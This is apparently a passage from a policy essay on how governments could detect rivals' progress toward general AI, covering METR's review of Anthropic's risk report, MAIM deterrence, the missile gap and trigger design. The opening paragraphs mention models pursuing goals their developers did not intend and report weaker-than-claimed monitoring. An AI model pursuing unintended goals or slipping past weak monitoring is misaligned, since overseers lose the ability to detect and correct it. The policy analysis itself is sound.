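One of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models describes the position on 15 July 2026, when its most capable model was an internal one, slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. METR reviewed that argument in October, with access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

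METR agreed mainly because it thought the models' abilities were still limited, not because it trusted the safeguards. The withheld examples made it think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the right conclusion by trusting the monitoring too much. The reason matters for a warning because the next model may not have those limits, whereas good monitoring might still work on it.

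The review also appeared more than three months after the date it covered. In an earlier review, which also drew on non-public material, METR (2026) had already found fault with Anthropic's case, concluding that the February report did not adequately support the company's argument about the risks of automated research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This helps outside analysts, who can't read the missing passages but know that METR did. If a company's report has no such statement from an outsider, the analyst should treat it as the company's own best case.

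### Can rivals observe each other?

Under some proposals, governments would respond to this kind of evidence with force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack and, if that fails, with missiles. Each state holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any such bid. Deterrence therefore depends on states noticing a bid in time and not mistaking something else for one.

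Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't rely on being able to track a rival's progress. He thinks the easiest things to watch, which are chips, computing power and data centres, are unreliable guides because a better algorithm can matter as much. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can even make matters worse, because an agent close enough to measure a rival's progress is close enough to steal the technology, and the rival may spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

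In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages Chinese data centres, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Each government also knows that the other may attack if it sees worrying signs, so both have a reason to attack early.

Arnold's main evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. This shows that counting chips can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence agencies missed the model, since officials can also be surprised because a warning never reached them or because they didn't believe it.

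Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think states would consider sabotage anyway, and would therefore do better to discuss limits, agree on how to verify them and start with milder forms of interference. They also name a specific activity to deter: a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They don't think the limits have to be exact. American generals have never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

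MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not make rivals easier to observe. But they don't explain how a state would detect the activity they want to deter inside a company. METR needed months of privileged access to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and was still unsure. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar objection, calling the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. The verification measures might eventually make detection possible, but until they exist, a policy of sabotage makes each false alarm much more harmful.

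*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI the most dangerous, because states can't count a rival's AI capabilities as they count missiles. She would therefore prefer quick development that rivals can follow through published test results and estimates of computing power. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and countries neglect safety. Kreps assumes that rivals will be open enough to judge one another's progress, but she doesn't show how this would come about. OpenAI gave some reason to doubt it in September, when it announced its success weeks before letting outsiders see most of the results.

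### The missile gap and the risk of false alarm

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Analysts had few photographs of Soviet bases, so they relied heavily on guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about mass production, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, argued for high estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, with photographs from new spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States already had more than that but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

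Analysts of Chinese AI could repeat each of these mistakes by treating a count of chips as a count of capable models, taking a company's boasts literally, or relying on experts whose employers would profit from alarm. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, say better data is the remedy. Without it, they argue, Americans can't tell whether they are developing AI too fast or too slowly. They call this the "calibration problem" and expect that, among other benefits, solving it would mean the United States did not "run faster than needed".

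The satellite photographs support them, since better data did correct the estimate. But the correction came after the election and didn't stop the build-up. Data also helps only if analysts will accept good news. In the same statement, Hannas and Chang give four reasons why the American lead is insecure: China is catching up quickly, it doesn't need the best models to win, it can copy or steal what it lacks, and it is exploring alternatives to language models. The last three reasons would still apply if Chinese models turned out to be far behind. It is hard to see what evidence would persuade a reader of this list that the United States could safely slow down.

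A watchlist aimed at one rival can also help create the race it was meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AGI affect what happens next by attracting money and talent. They compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. A warning that China is close to general AI could persuade the US government to spend more, and Chinese analysts would then report that the Americans were speeding up.

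Experts at a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol also cautioned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI. They thought that rivalry between companies was driving the competition more than governments were, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). An analyst who reports every Chinese advance as a move in a race between states is therefore assuming something that is disputed.

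Analysts can reduce this risk by running the same list on American companies. If new data centres, secretive teams and rationed customers appear in both countries, they are evidence that the industry is growing, but only weak evidence of a special Chinese effort. Analysts can also check how often their reports have lowered the estimate. If a year of reports has only raised it, the list is biased unless China's progress that year was exceptional.

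### Trip wires and reassessment triggers

How sure an analyst needs to be depends on what the official might do. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a false alarm, *M* the cost of failing to respond to a real danger, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. If a response would prevent the harm completely, it is worth making when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Analysts can give a useful warning without settling on an exact probability. Suppose an American official could ask Beijing about a suspicious laboratory, and that missing a real programme would be 99 times as bad as asking a needless question. The official should ask if the probability of a programme is above 1 per cent. If a mistaken attack on the laboratory would be four times as bad as missing a real programme, an attack would make sense only above 80 per cent. In the earlier example of the state-backed laboratory, the analyst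 put the chance of a hidden effort between 25 and 75 per cent. Anywhere in that range, the official should ask Beijing but not attack.

A *trip wire* is a threshold that triggers a response fixed in advance. Sarma and colleagues advise caution about using their capability indicators as trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people will argue about what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

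Yet they also recommend the reassessment triggers mentioned earlier, such as AI that finishes software projects lasting several weeks. This is consistent with their advice against trip wires, because a reassessment trigger commits officials only to reviewing their plans. But their evidence against trip wires also counts against reassessment triggers. Officials who ignored earlier milestones could hold a review and still ignore the next one. To prevent that, officials should settle most of the details before anyone crosses the threshold.

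For the trigger on software projects, the details might be as follows.

| Decision | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 80 hours of work for a skilled engineer | This is two working weeks, however quickly the AI finishes |
| Independence | No human help after the initial instructions | Otherwise a person may be doing the hardest part |
| Test | 20 unpublished projects chosen by outside testers | The developer can't pick projects that suit its model |
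| Pass mark | 10 projects finished well enough for an experienced engineer to accept | One success could be luck |
| Models nobody outside can test | A company's claim plus two independent signs of internal use | Officials would otherwise have to wait for a release |
| Response | A review within 14 days, led by a named official | Nobody can put off the decision to meet |

With a pass mark of 10 out of 20, an AI with a true success rate of 25 per cent on such projects would pass about 1 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 70 per cent would pass about 98 per cent of the time. An AI with a true rate near 50 per cent could easily pass or fail, so the testers should report the score as well as whether it passed.

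An early trigger would give officials time to prepare. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a trigger at 40 hours comes four months before AI reaches 80 hours. But if the laboratory has a hidden lead of four months, it will already have an 80-hour model when testers see the 40-hour one. A trigger at 20 hours would still give officials four months to prepare.

Officials would start the review with any plans that assume general AI is many years away, since Sarma and colleagues say that crossing this threshold should force a revision of those assumptions. They would then ask whether an organisation in China could have the same ability, and how soon that organisation could use it for AI research. They should also agree beforehand on what to do if they can't decide. For example, reviews could become monthly, and the government could ask American developers for more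 access to their unreleased models.

Other policies need different triggers, or none. Sarma and colleagues would continue support for innovation regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses, but unemployment and retraining systems take years to build, so the government has to build them beforehand.

### Who would receive the warning?

Somebody has to produce the warning, and somebody with authority has to read it. Hannas and Chang, who had both worked for the CIA, told the Senate forum in December 2023 that no country outside China had a strong, dedicated effort to monitor Chinese science and technology. They described existing work by intelligence agencies and think tanks, including their own, as short-term, sporadic and "forgotten days after" publication. They partly blamed the agencies' preference for secrets, since agencies tend to treat open sources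 as an aid to classified work.

Hannas and Chang wanted a national centre inside the government to follow rivals' AI through open sources. They said congressional committees liked the idea but found it hard to carry out, mainly because of "ownership", the same obstacle the pilot had met. Hannas and Chang do this kind of work themselves, so they had an interest in recommending more of it. But a commission that reviewed intelligence research in 2013 had already found that US agencies mostly ignored rivals' non-military research.

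The 2025 forum at the Capitol, attended by about 80 people from government, industry and research, led the Federation of American Scientists to propose a different approach, a coordination hub for advanced AI. The hub would be modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines what different agencies know about terrorist threats. It would bring together intelligence, planning and policy on advanced AI without directing the technology's development. It could use *signposts*, observable signs that AI is nearing a dangerous ability, such as automating much of AI research or working alone for long periods.

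The centre that Hannas and Chang want would find and translate the evidence, and the proposed hub would get it to people who can respond. Without the centre, the hub might have little new to share about China, and the centre could produce more reports that officials forget within days if there were no hub to pass them on. The hub would also need regular exercises, because officials watching for general AI might wait years for their first serious warning, whereas counterterrorism officials deal with real plots every year.

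Congress has given the Pentagon part of the job. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 told the secretary of defence to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its duties include studying where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and assessing rivals' pursuit of it. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its mandate expires at the end of 2027. It has a legal duty to look at the question, but a single report doesn't provide regular monitoring. The worked target also runs to the end of 2028, a year after the committee is due to close.

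The official preparing for talks with Beijing needs something much shorter than a report to Congress. Sarma and colleagues note that a bare probability is of little use to decision-makers because it doesn't tell them whether anything they do would change it. A warning about the state-backed laboratory should therefore include a possible action, along with the main doubts. It might read:

> Since June, we have raised our estimate of the chance that this laboratory is running an undisclosed general AI effort. We now put it between 25 and 75 per cent. A research team has stopped publishing, and the laboratory has bought far more computing power than its products need. A change of owner could explain both, and we are checking for one. Nobody outside the laboratory has tested its newest model, so we can't say how close it is to success. We suggest asking at next month's talks how Chinese laboratories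 supervise AI agents that do research. Asking would do little harm if we are wrong. We do not think the evidence justifies new sanctions. We will report again on 1 March, or sooner if we learn who is using the chips.
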